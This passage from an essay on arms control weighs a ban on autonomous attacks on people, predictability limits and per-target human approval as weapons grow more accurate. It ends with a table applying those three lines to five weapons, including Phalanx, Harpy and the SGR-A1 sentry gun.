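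The proposed ban on targeting people rests on several reasons. Better software might recognise a surrendering soldier, which would weaken the ICRC's point about violations in combat. It would strengthen the worry about police and criminals, because a weapon that reliably finds one face in a crowd is more useful to a dictator or an assassin than one that often misses. The objection from dignity would barely change, since most versions of it do not depend on errors. A ban on these combined grounds could therefore still be justified if the technology improved greatly, but its supporters should not defend it mainly by saying that machines make mistakes.

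A strict requirement that a person approve each target would also continue to apply as the technology improved. As long as people catch mistakes that machines miss, the requirement saves lives as well as keeping the decision in human hands. If machines became much more accurate than their reviewers, the requirement would lead to deaths whenever a reviewer wrongly overruled the software or took too long, and only a moral reason could justify it. The looser kind of control would adapt, because a commander can control a more reliable weapon over a wider area and for longer.

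Treaties can allow for this difference. States could set limits on area, duration and error rates for a fixed period and review them every five years as the technology changes. An expiry date would make less sense for a ban based on what people owe each other. Diplomats can sign the same ban for different reasons, but they will probably disagree about whether to keep it when somebody demonstrates a weapon that hardly ever makes a mistake.

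The table applies the three lines to five existing weapons. The approval column uses the strict version of that line because the looser version would mostly duplicate the predictability column. The V2U entries depend on Ukraine's description of the weapon being correct.

| Weapon | No autonomous attacks on people | Effects must be predictable | A person must approve each target | What an inspector could check |
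|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with target lock | Allowed; the operator chose the target | Allowed, if the lock lasts only seconds | Allowed | Very little; a longer search after losing the target is only a setting |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Allowed; it fires at missiles and aircraft | Allowed on the open sea, doubtful near other aircraft | Forbidden without an exception for defence | That its radar and gun suit only short-range defence |
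| Harpy in autonomous mode | Allowed, although a radar's crew may die | Allowed for a short search of checked ground, doubtful for nine hours over unchecked ground | Forbidden | That its sensor detects only radar signals, but not where an army will send it |
| SGR-A1 sentry gun | Forbidden if it fires without approval | Doubtful; it may not recognise a defector or a surrender | Allowed only if an operator approves each attack | Very little; approval may be only a setting |
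| V2U | Forbidden if its target profile includes people | Probably forbidden until tests show how it chooses targets | Forbidden | Perhaps what it can recognise, from code in wreckage |
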